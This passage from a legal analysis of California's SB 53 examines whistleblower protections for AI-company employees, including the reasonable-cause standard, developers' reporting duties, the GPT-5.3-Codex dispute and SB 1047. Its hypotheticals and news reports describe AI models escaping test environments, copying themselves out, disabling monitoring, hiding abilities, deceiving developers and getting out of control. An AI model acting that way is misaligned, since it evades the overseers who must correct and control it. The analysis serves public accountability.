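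Both courts decided only that a jury could find the belief reasonable, so neither Ross nor Killgore had won his case at this stage. Such a ruling still helps an employee, because a judge can end a case early only if reasonable people could not disagree. Employees can still lose before trial, however. In *Veto v. the Boeing Company*, the Ninth Circuit quoted this rule and upheld a pretrial judgment for Boeing on a section 1102.5 claim.

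### An employee who turns out to be wrong

An employee can be mistaken and still be protected. The Ninth Circuit explained in Killgore's case that the question is whether the employee reasonably believed there was a violation when reporting it, not whether there was one. Carter is hard to reconcile with this, because the court there gave as its first reason for rejecting his claim that the football coach had broken no law. If that reason were enough, the law would never protect a mistaken employee. The Ninth Circuit's later statement is better because it fits the words "cause to believe". Carter would still lose without the first reason, because his belief failed both halves of the test.

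Ross and Killgore are imperfect examples of the rule protecting honest mistakes, because neither man was clearly wrong. Ross's office eventually dropped the case, and the Ninth Circuit largely agreed with Killgore's reading of the regulations. The protection therefore rests more on how the courts have stated the rule than on the facts of these two cases.

A researcher who reports a 2 percent chance of an attack is not wrong merely because no attack occurs. More often, a mistake will come to light through later tests. Suppose a researcher reads in a log that a model has copied itself to an outside server and reports it, and a week later an engineer discovers that the logging software had recorded the wrong address. The model never left. The researcher should keep protection if the log looked genuine and there was no easy way to check it. (Mistakes about what the act requires, as opposed to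 what a model did, matter mainly for the violation trigger.)

Judging the belief as of the time of the report can also hurt an employee. Suppose an engineer reports on a hunch that a model is dangerous, and six months later the model helps someone carry out an attack. The attack shows that the engineer was right, but the engineer still lacked reasonable cause for the belief when reporting it.

### Reporting what the recipient already knows

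In Kolla's, the California Supreme Court rejected the argument that, under section 1102.5, an employee has not "disclosed" information if the employer already knows it. An AI developer might make the same argument about an employee's complaint over test results, since its managers will often have seen those results too.

The case concerned a bartender at an Orange County nightclub who complained to the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her, threatened to report her to the immigration authorities and told her never to return. A lower court ruled that she had disclosed nothing, because the owner already knew whether he had paid her. The state Supreme Court reversed. It noted that dictionaries also define "disclose" as making something openly known, and that the statute protects reports to a colleague who can "investigate" or "correct" a violation, not only one who can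 "discover" it. The court also worried that if the statute protected only reports of new information, a second employee who confirmed a colleague's complaint would have no protection, and the employer would lose useful corroboration.

The reasoning should apply to SB 53, because section 1107.1(a) also protects "disclosing" information and uses the same three verbs to describe the colleagues who may receive it. If one researcher reports an alarming test and a second sends the same manager an independent analysis of it, both have made disclosures. This should hold even if the developer has already published the result, although Kolla's did not involve a public fact. If an employee only repeats a published warning, the question is whether the published facts are enough to show a specific danger.

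### The disinterested observer

Federal courts describe the objective half of the test in more detail. John White ran education programs at an Air Force base in Nevada. In 1992 he criticized new quality standards for the colleges that taught there as too burdensome and likely to reduce airmen's opportunities to study. After the Air Force moved him to another job, he claimed retaliation for disclosing gross mismanagement. The Merit Systems Protection Board accepted that his belief was reasonable because he knew the program well and employees in similar positions agreed with him.

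In *Lachance v. White* (1999), the Federal Circuit ruled that agreement among colleagues was relevant but not enough to show that an employee's belief was reasonable. The Merit Systems Protection Board also had to examine the facts itself and ask whether a "disinterested observer" with the essential facts "known to and readily ascertainable by the employee" could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

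This is closer to Killgore's case than it looks. The Ninth Circuit also relied on a colleague's opinion, but only after finding that the regulations supported him. An AI employee with ten signatures on a petition and no test results would probably fail in either court.

The words "readily ascertainable" mean that an employee cannot ignore evidence that is easy to find. Suppose an employee comes across a transcript in which a model explains how it will disable its monitoring. If the first line of the test's description states that researchers had instructed the model to behave this way, a disinterested observer would have read it, and an employee who did not would lose protection.

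The same words also protect employees whose employer withheld relevant information. When White's case returned to the Federal Circuit in *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the court explained that an agency cannot defeat a claim with facts that the employee could not reasonably have obtained at the time. This could matter a great deal at AI companies that restrict security plans and unreleased models to small groups. If a developer hides its safeguards from its safety researchers, it cannot fairly call them unreasonable for not taking those safeguards into account.

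California courts could adopt the disinterested-observer test, since it is much the same as the "objective reasonableness" standard in Kolla's, but they should leave out some of what accompanied it in the Federal Circuit's 1999 opinion. The court wrote that a review would start from a presumption that officials act properly, which only "irrefragable proof" could overcome. It accepted in 2004 that employees do not need such proof, and the presumption concerns public officials, so an AI company could not rely on it. The 1999 opinion also told the Board to consider the employee's personal bias. This fits California law badly, because the appeals court in Mize-Kurzman's case refused to let jurors hold an employee's personal motives against her, so only the observer has to be disinterested.

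### Whether expertise helps or hurts

Neither SB 53 nor the California decisions specify whether the reasonable person is assumed to have the employee's training. Federal law suggests so. The Ninth Circuit (2024) described a test under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, based on what a reasonable employee "in the same or similar circumstances might believe". Those circumstances would naturally include training.

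Expertise can work against an employee. In Lachance, the Federal Circuit cited an earlier case in which a Treasury Department examiner lost partly because the relevant rules were clear and an examiner with his experience should have understood them. If a model wrote a recipe for a nerve agent that any chemist would recognize as useless, a chemist on the safety team could not reasonably report it as a danger. A software engineer perhaps could, unless they could easily have asked the chemist.

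But expertise also lets an employee see dangers that other people would miss. A biologist might notice that a model has corrected a subtle error that had stopped most novices from growing a virus. To an outsider, the model's answer would look like ordinary laboratory instructions. If the test used an untrained observer, the biologist's best evidence would not count. That would be strange in a law that protects only employees responsible for these risks.

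Expertise should help AI safety researchers more than it hurts them. The examiner had clear rules to consult, but researchers still disagree about what many AI evaluations show. A court should therefore hesitate to call an expert unreasonable for taking one side of an open question. Experts still have to explain their reasons, though. Etzel, the pediatrician who criticized the federal lead plan, knew her subject very well but lost because her warning was too general.

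### Disagreements over policy

One objection to the broad reading of "disclose" in Kolla's was that it would turn ordinary workplace disputes into whistleblower cases. The California Supreme Court answered that the objective reasonableness requirement already excludes reports that involve "only disagreements over discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics" or similar matters. The California Court of Appeal had likewise described Carter's report as essentially a disagreement between two coaches about how to advise athletes.

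A developer could try to use this language against almost any report of danger, because decisions about when to release a model, how long to test it and how much to spend on security are all discretionary. The argument has some force under section 1102.5 but is weak under the danger trigger, which also covers lawful choices.

The key word in the California Supreme Court's sentence is "only". One way to apply it is to cross out everything the whistleblower's report says the company should do, and ask whether the remaining facts could lead a reasonable person to see a danger. Nothing would remain of "We should delay the release and double the safety budget", but "We should delay the release, because the model took over a simulated power station in 9 of 40 attempts" would still include the test result, which is relevant to the danger.

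White lost in 2004 because the Federal Circuit held that a policy is gross mismanagement only if no reasonable person could defend it. The court added in a footnote that this requirement does not apply to reports of legal violations. When Chambers appealed, the court held that it does not apply to reports of danger either. An AI employee should therefore not have to show that every reasonable person would oppose the release.

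### Four kinds of uncertain evidence

An employee's evidence about a frontier model will seldom be as clear as a DNA test. Suppose a researcher finds that a model escapes its test environment in 1 of 50 trials without being told to. Using a standard statistical method, the researcher can conclude only that the true rate probably lies between 0.05 percent and 11 percent. Even the low end could be serious for a model that will run millions of times.

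Whether one result is enough depends mainly on what it shows and how easily the researcher could check it. If repeating the test takes an hour, a disinterested observer would probably repeat it before writing to the Attorney General. If the test takes a month of computing time, or a manager has refused permission to repeat it, the single result should count for more. The employee also has to connect the escape to a catastrophe, for example by showing that the same model can attack industrial control systems.

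An employee does not need to be certain of the danger. In Ross's case, the California Court of Appeal described protected activity as disclosing "reasonably based suspicions" of illegal activity. If a researcher says, "I don't know whether this result means anything," the developer could argue that the researcher did not actually believe there was a danger, but accepting that argument would punish people for being honest about uncertainty. Catastrophic risk is a matter of probability, so a researcher who sees a 30 percent chance that the result is genuine, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, believes there is a 3 percent risk of catastrophe. But an employee who only finds the result odd, without forming any view about danger, does not meet the first half of the test.

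Suppose six researchers examine the same result. Three think the model tried to escape, and three think a flaw in the test misled it. An employee who reports the danger should usually be in a good position, because a judge can take the question away from a jury only when reasonable people could not disagree, and here the developer's own staff disagree. White's case was different because his claim required broad agreement, and he knew of complaints from only 13 of at least 50 participating institutions. A report of danger does not require broad agreement.

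The reasons behind the split matter more than the number of people on each side. If the three skeptics have found the faulty line of code and shown it to the employee, the flaw is now one of the facts the employee knows, and it would be unreasonable to keep reporting the escape without answering them. In Killgore's case, the colleague who had called the omission probably illegal became less worried after seeing how much the Army did to inform the public, but the Ninth Circuit still counted her earlier opinion in his favor.

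Damage estimates can be just as uncertain. For example, a model might be able to shut down a regional hospital network on its own, killing several patients and causing between $500 million and $3 billion in property damage. As with an uncertain death toll, a material chance of passing the $1 billion threshold should be enough.

If every figure in the range is equally likely, the chance that an attack would exceed the threshold is 80 percent. If the employee also thinks an attack has a 5 percent chance of happening, the overall risk is 4 percent. If most of the evidence instead points toward the bottom of the range, so that only 20 percent of attacks would exceed the threshold, the overall risk falls to 1 percent. Either risk could be material, but the developer would ask where the $3 billion figure came from. A figure based on the cost of rebuilding similar networks is much better than one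 chosen because it exceeds the threshold.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative recommended that the bill expressly protect good-faith reports even if the risk later proved to be below the threshold. The enacted standard should already protect these reports if the original estimate was reasonable. The group also proposed an advisory service to help employees judge the scale of a risk before reporting it, with protection for those consultations. The enacted provisions do not include this service, so employees must estimate the scale of a risk without official help.

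Safeguards can make an alarming result out of date. Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the developer then adds a filter that blocks 99 percent of such requests. A researcher who knows about the filter has to take it into account. But if each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The researcher could reasonably believe that the danger remains, unless the developer also bans users after a few blocked attempts.

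The researcher should ask about such bans before reporting, because the answer may be readily ascertainable. If the team in charge of safeguards refuses to answer, a court should judge the researcher on the information that was available. A filter on the developer's own service would also not stop someone who had stolen the model's weights.

### Good faith and the anonymous channel

A covered employee's belief must be sincere but need not be reasonable for them to use the anonymous internal channel that large frontier developers must run. Section 1107.1(e) opens the channel to a covered employee who "believes in good faith" that one of the triggers applies.

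The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the mismatch between the reporting channel and section 1107.1(a), which protects employees from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Suppose an employee strongly suspects, on little evidence, that a model is hiding its abilities, and reports this through the channel. Only four people had access to the model, so the company identifies and fires the employee. The employee used the channel as the law intended but has no claim under section 1107.1(a) or section 1102.5, because both require reasonable cause.

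The employee might still sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, as Carter did. Carter lost because he could not tie his claim to a statute. This employee could cite section 1107.1(e) and argue that a company defeats the Legislature's purpose when it identifies and fires people for using a channel the company must provide. The developer would answer that the Legislature chose a stricter standard for retaliation, and that courts should not let employees avoid it by bringing a more general claim. The employee's argument seems respectable, but it is far from certain to succeed.

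There is a reasonable defense of the two standards. A mistaken report through the channel takes up a little of the company's time, so it makes sense to let almost anyone sincere use it. A retaliation claim exposes the company to damages, a court order and a heavy burden of proof, and sincerity alone would be a weak basis for that. Some people sincerely believe that every new model will kill everyone, and under a good-faith standard they could all claim retaliation regardless of the evidence for that belief. The reasonableness requirement is also fairly lenient, so only a small group of employees should qualify to use the channel but not to claim retaliation.

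Employees cannot know in advance whether they belong to that group, because a judge will decide years later. A nervous employee may not report at all, which would make the channel less useful as an early warning.

Protecting good-faith reports from retaliation has precedent. The Department of Energy's *Matter of Roger W. Hardwick* describes a 1992 federal rule that barred companies running the department's facilities from punishing employees who disclosed what they "in good faith" believed was evidence of fraud or gross mismanagement. California also protects good-faith reports by its own state employees. The Legislature could close most of the gap by forbidding retaliation against anyone who uses the anonymous channel in good faith, while keeping the stricter standard for reports to the Attorney General. This would burden developers very little, since a company has no good reason to punish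 a sincere internal report.

Until then, the channel may also help an employee build reasonable cause. The Institute notes that developers must send monthly updates to the person who reported and tell their boards about the reports every quarter. If an update explains convincingly why the test was faulty, the employee has a good reason to stop. If the company confirms the result but plans to do nothing, the employee has much better grounds for going to the Attorney General than a suspicion alone provided.

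## Reports that the developer has violated the act

A covered employee may know that a developer has broken a rule without knowing how many people its model could hurt. The violation trigger protects such a report if the rule is in Chapter 25.1, so its scope depends on what the chapter requires. The chapter requires developers to publish certain documents, report certain incidents and avoid misleading statements. Large developers must also keep the safety promises they publish, but the chapter does not require developers to build safe models.

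### The duties in Chapter 25.1

| Duty | Who has it | Example of a report |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large developers | The framework promises an outside review before each release, and the company skipped the last one |
| Review the framework every year and publish material changes within 30 days | Large developers | The company dropped a safeguard three months ago and has not published the change |
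| Publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | The company released a model without stating the restrictions on its use |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to that report | Large developers | The summary leaves out the only test with an alarming result |
| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk assessments about internal use | Large developers | The company finished an assessment in the spring and never sent a summary |
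| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | The company learned a month ago that an escaped model had caused a death, and has told no authority |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | The company told customers that it had tested for weapons risks when it had not |
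| Make no such statement about compliance with the framework | Large developers | The chief executive claimed full compliance after staff had told her about a breach |

The framework is the most important of these documents. According to the text that GovBuddy reproduces, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish protocols covering ten topics. The topics include how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. A developer that breaks a commitment in its published framework violates state law.

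Every frontier developer's transparency report must give basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The report is due only when the developer deploys the model, meaning it makes the model available to third parties for something other than development or evaluation. Models used only by the company's own staff are instead covered by the summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, which are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer has given the office in writing. The developer must summarize "any assessment" of internal use, so one that never makes an assessment has nothing to send. But its framework must address internal use, and if the developer promises an assessment there and never does it, an employee can report that.

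The duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow, because most types involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not require a company to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger. A developer can therefore discover that its model would help someone make a nerve agent, tell nobody, and still comply with the incident rules. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, which the developer may have to report before anyone is hurt.

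The ban on misleading statements does not cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a company announces on Monday that no test has shown dangerous hacking ability, and a test on Tuesday shows it, Monday's statement was probably lawful. Repeating it on Friday would be unlawful if the people responsible for the statement knew the result or should have checked. Employees can be especially useful here because outsiders seldom know what a company knew when it made a statement. The ban also covers unpublished statements, so a false assurance in a private sales meeting could violate it.

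### Danger without a violation, and the reverse

Suppose a covered employee at a frontier developer with $200 million in annual revenue discovers that the company's new model can guide a novice through growing a deadly virus. The company publishes the basic facts about the model, makes no claim about biological risks and releases it. The company is too small to need a framework or to publish risk assessments, and there has been no incident to report. It has probably not violated Chapter 25.1, but the employee can use the danger trigger.

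Suppose staff at a large developer assessed whether an internal coding agent could sabotage the company's research and found convincing evidence that it could not. Nobody sent a summary of the assessment to the Office of Emergency Services, and the deadline passed four months ago. A covered employee who tells the Attorney General about the missing summary can use the violation trigger, even though no one is in danger.

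The two triggers overlap when a developer conceals a serious risk. If a company claims in its published summary that a model cannot attack industrial control systems, but the model did so in a third of internal trials, the employee can report both a false statement and a danger. Reporting both helps if a judge decides that the attacks could not kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, because the employee could still rely on the false statement. If the judge instead decides that the summary fairly described ambiguous results, the danger might still qualify.

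Chapter 25.1's own link to catastrophic risk also limits the violation trigger. A developer that falsely claims its chatbot never gives bad medical advice does not violate the chapter, because bad medical advice is not one of the listed kinds of catastrophe. Falsely claiming to have tested for catastrophic risks does violate it, even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the claim is about how the developer manages those risks.

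### Employees outside the safety team

Because section 1102.5 covers violations of any state statute, including Chapter 25.1, a marketing manager who knows that a risk summary is false has nearly the same ground for protection as a safety researcher. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the remedies are similar, since in section 1102.5 cases the burden of proof also shifts to the employer and courts can grant injunctions.

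This matters because the people most likely to notice a violation may not be covered employees. For example, a lawyer who drafts transparency reports may know exactly what the company left out without being responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. (A lawyer also has professional duties of confidentiality, which SB 53 does not mention.)

Some differences remain between covered employees and others. Section 1107.1(e) requires the anonymous internal channel only for covered employees, although the Institute thinks all employees can most likely use it to report violations of law. Chapter 25.1 expressly exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law, but a marketing manager's letter would need some other exemption. Section 1107.1's ban on restrictive contracts does not cover the manager's confidentiality agreement.

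The Institute also criticizes the state's penalty for retaliation as too small. A large developer could owe up to $1 million for hiding an incident but only $10,000 for firing the person who reported it. This comparison leaves out the employee's lawsuit, in which damages for a highly paid engineer could be much larger than either figure.

### A breach that has not happened yet

The violation trigger protects reports that the developer "has violated" the chapter, which suggests a past breach. Suppose an engineer sees a draft transparency report that conceals a failed test, and the company plans to release the model soon. If she writes to the Attorney General before the release, the company can say that it had not violated anything and might have corrected the draft. The same letter would be protected if she sent it after the release. The anonymous channel has the same gap, because section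 1107.1(e) covers reports that the developer "violated" the chapter.

The engineer could argue that this result is absurd, because the Attorney General can do more with a warning on Thursday than with a complaint on Friday, and that the act requires liberal construction. She could also cite Killgore's case, which the Ninth Circuit let go to a jury even though his team was still preparing the assessment he complained about. But the developer has the better argument from the wording. The Legislature used words such as "foreseeable" and "could pose" when it wanted to cover future events, and the danger trigger already covers harm that has not happened.

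There is often an earlier breach to report. A large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model, so if managers approved the release without a review the framework promises, the violation happened before Friday. A misleading draft that the company has already sent to a customer also counts as a statement. If managers order the engineer to write the false summary herself, she can refuse, and section 1102.5 protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts.

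It may be hard to tell whether a developer has missed the deadline for reporting an incident. The 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. A developer might count from the day its lawyers concluded that the event qualified, while an employee might count from the day an engineer saw the logs. The text gives some support to the employee's reading because it refers to discovering the incident, not classifying it. The employee may also not know whether the company has already filed a confidential report. Asking the company is sensible, and the Institute observes that the law gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported, to avoid unnecessary complaints.

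### Breaches that carry no penalty

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under section 22757.15, and only large developers have to pay them. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under that section. Even a large developer might avoid a penalty for some breaches, such as failing to review its framework every year or failing to keep unredacted copies of its documents for five years, because these do not clearly fit any of the violations listed in the section.

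An employee can probably still report breaches of duties that carry no penalty, because the violation trigger covers violations of Chapter 25.1 whether or not they are penalized. The chapter uses different language for its aspirations, which weakens any argument that a duty without a penalty is merely one of them. It says that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to follow industry best practices in their disclosures, and to report incidents involving models below the frontier. Ignoring that encouragement is not a violation, so an employee who reports it has no protection on this ground.

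The Attorney General might also be able to sue a smaller company under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. The company would object that the Legislature deliberately spared it from penalties. The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law. No court has decided the question, and an employee's protection does not depend on the answer.

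### Misreading the act

An employee who is wrong about the law can still have reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation, and SB 53 makes some mistakes easy. For example, a theft of model weights that causes only property loss is a critical safety incident under the Labor Code's whistleblower provisions but not under Chapter 25.1. An engineer without legal training who reads the Labor Code definition could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the company had to report a theft that cost a customer $3 million.

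The employee's position is weaker when the act is clear. Someone who complains that the company published no transparency report for a model that only its own staff use has overlooked the act's definition of "deploy", which doesn't cover internal use. A court might excuse this mistake in a junior engineer, but probably not in the compliance officer who writes the reports. The federal courts took a similar view of the Treasury examiner who should have understood the rules of his own field.

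Many cases will fall between these two. Suppose a developer gives a new model to 40 companies for "evaluation", and several of them immediately use it to serve their customers. The developer did not have to publish a transparency report if evaluation was the primary purpose. An employee who has seen both the contracts and the usage figures could reasonably conclude that evaluation was not the primary purpose. An employee who has received a legal memo rejecting that conclusion should explain why the memo is wrong, since a court will ask whether the belief was still reasonable after the employee read it.

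### How a vague framework narrows what employees can report

Suppose one developer's framework says, "We will not release a model that succeeds in more than 5 percent of our weapons tests until two outside experts approve the safeguards." If the developer releases a model with a 9 percent success rate and no outside approval, an employee can report the violation in one sentence. If another developer promises to "apply mitigations appropriate to the level of risk", an employee reporting the same facts has to argue that the mitigations were inappropriate, and the company will answer that its managers were entitled to make that judgment.

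The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise little. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the companies are writing the standards by which others judge them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats the right level of detail as one of the choices California still must make in carrying out the act. Chapter 25.1 does not expressly give any agency the power to prescribe that detail.

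The act limits how vague a framework can be. The framework must describe how the developer approaches each of the ten topics, including how it defines its risk thresholds. If it says only that the developer takes thresholds seriously, an employee can report that the document does not comply. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", so this argument does not depend on the developer having broken a particular promise. A developer that keeps its framework vague but boasts elsewhere about rigorous testing also risks making a misleading statement.

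A developer could also publish a short framework for legal purposes alongside a more ambitious safety policy, and claim that only the short framework is binding. The employee could reasonably answer that the policy also counts as a framework, whatever the company calls it, because Chapter 25.1 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A court might still accept the developer's label, particularly if the policy says it is voluntary and the short framework covers everything the law requires.

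Developers may also weaken a framework after publishing it. They have 30 days to publish a material change and justify it, so a company could drop a commitment, release a model the next day and announce the change weeks later. An employee who reports before the announcement that the release broke the published framework may be mistaken, but would have good reason for the belief unless the company had told its staff about the change. If the company wrote down the change only after the release, the employee may be right.

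### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first prominent accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 depended on the interpretation of an ambiguous framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in its safety report that this was its first launch treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

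Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special protections when a model reaches High in cybersecurity. These are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said that its framework was ambiguously worded, and that it had intended to require the extra protections only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy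 and relied on indirect tests.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

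Whether OpenAI violated the act depends on what its framework meant. A court could borrow the contract law principle that an ambiguous clause is interpreted against the party that wrote it. That would suit a law under which developers write their own rules, and would discourage vague frameworks. OpenAI could answer that a framework is not a contract and that courts should not impose penalties under unclear rules. The act has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so OpenAI's good faith would matter if it were accused of making a misleading statement. The act has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, although the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

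An OpenAI employee who had reported the missing protections would not have needed to win that argument. The company had called the wording ambiguous, and outside specialists read it as the employee did, so it would be hard to call the employee's reading unreasonable. The employee would have had to consider OpenAI's explanation but not accept it. Internal evidence could have made the case much stronger. For example, an earlier memo that treated the protections as mandatory would suggest that OpenAI had changed its rule, not clarified it.

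A representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of mid-November 2026, there is no known official finding on whether the release broke the act.

### Later allegations and enforcement so far

A similar accusation followed in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest risk level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin said that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed but acknowledged that this was open to dispute, because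 the threshold refers to finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether these flaws were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

The July article called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement. It was voluntary when OpenAI adopted it, but large developers have had to comply with their frontier AI frameworks since January 2026. If the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's framework under the act, an employee who knew that the company had classified a model as Critical and kept developing it without the promised safeguards could have reported a violation. An employee who only disagreed with the classification would have had a harder case, but might still have succeeded, because the criteria are written down and the employee would have had the test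 results.

No civil action for penalties under section 22757.15 is known so far. Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building an AI accountability program. When his office announced its subpoena to OpenAI, it said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, his November lawsuit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The unfair competition claim could in principle rest partly on breaches of SB 53, but neither it nor the public nuisance claim arises under the act.

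California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which its agents got out of control during tests, but had made only 27 of them public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Chapter 25.1 does not require developers to make incidents public, and they must report loss of control to the state only if it causes death or bodily injury or fits another listed kind of incident. An employee who knew about the other incidents therefore could not assume that OpenAI violated the act by not disclosing them. The employee would have a much better case if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list, since that could be a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

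## How SB 1047 worded the test: unreasonable risk of critical harm

SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, would have banned the release of AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its whistleblower clause used the same test. SB 53 has no such ban. The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, the Senate approved it the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. Courts will not apply SB 1047's wording, but lawyers may cite it when they argue about what SB 53 means.

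### The two grounds in section 22607

Section 22607 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from preventing or punishing certain employee reports to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The employee would have needed "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer was "out of compliance" with section 22603, which contained most of the bill's safety duties, or that an AI model "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm". A report on the second ground would have qualified "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

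SB 1047 used the same standard of belief as SB 53. Broad-Cavanagh (2024), in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, concluded that the bill would have protected an employee with good reason to suspect a violation, even if none had occurred.

The unreasonable-risk test applied to any "artificial intelligence model, including a model that is not a covered model". Covered models were mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The model did not have to be the employer's own, so an engineer who discovered that a competitor's model could help someone spread a pathogen could have reported it. Under SB 53, the danger must come from the activities of the employee's own company.

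The reference to smaller models did not fit the rest of the bill. The definition of critical harm included only harms "caused or materially enabled by a covered model" or a derivative of one. A developer could therefore have argued that harm caused by a small model alone was not critical harm, even if many people died. The employee would have answered that this reading left the reference to smaller models with almost no effect, since it would apply only in odd cases, such as a small hacking tool that helps a covered model carry out an attack. The employee's answer is better because the Legislature mentioned smaller models deliberately, but the summary at the front of the bill gave the developer some support by referring only to "the covered model". SB 53 avoids the problem because the Labor Code defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models of any size.

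SB 1047 also protected more people than SB 53 does. It covered all of a developer's employees, its corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisors who worked on the risk of critical harm. But section 22607 protected only reports to the two state officials, so an employee who told a manager about a dangerous model would usually have had to rely on section 1102.5. The bill let those officials publish a complaint, with confidential information removed, if they thought this would serve the public interest. SB 53 instead exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law.

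### The duty behind the clause

Section 22603 used the phrase "unreasonable risk" to set the developer's own duties. Before training a covered model, a developer had to "take reasonable care" to prevent the model from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Section 22603(c) banned the developer from releasing the model, or using it for most other purposes, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such harm. The ban did not mention reasonable care, so a developer that tested a model diligently but misjudged the results could still have violated the ban.

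This overlap would have helped employees. Suppose a company releases a covered model that guides novices through making a nerve agent, and a cheap filter would stop it. Under SB 1047, an employee who reported the model would have been reporting both an unreasonable risk and a violation. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation, so a recruiter who learned the facts could have told a manager and claimed protection. Under SB 53, the same release might break no law, in which case neither statute would protect the recruiter.

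SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General do more with the report. The Attorney General could have sued to stop the violation and, if it caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $300 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

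Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the need for whistleblower protections "goes hand in hand with other rules". Broad-Cavanagh took her to mean that without rules on AI, potential whistleblowers can hardly know whether the law protects their objections. This is a good argument for SB 1047's design, although a rule against "unreasonable" risk gives employees little guidance. They could much more easily recognize that a company had skipped its annual audit, which SB 1047 also required, than decide whether a risk was unreasonable.

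The ground for reporting risks would still have covered some cases that the ground for reporting violations did not. Section 22603(c) did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, so a developer could have been testing a dangerous model carefully and lawfully. An employee who thought the test environment was too weak could have reported the risk anyway. Section 22603 also did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a federal contract, but section 22607 had no such exception, and the definition of critical harm did not exclude lawful federal activity. An employee worried about a model built for a military agency would therefore have been much better protected than under SB 53.

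### When a risk is unreasonable

SB 1047 did not define "unreasonable risk", but the phrase is common in negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Almost every useful activity creates some risk, so courts decide whether a risk was unreasonable by weighing it against the burden of reducing it.

The best-known version of this comparison comes from a 1947 federal appeals case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A barge with nobody on board broke loose in New York Harbor, collided with a tanker and sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept an attendant on it. He reasoned that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P times L. Lawyers call this the Hand formula.

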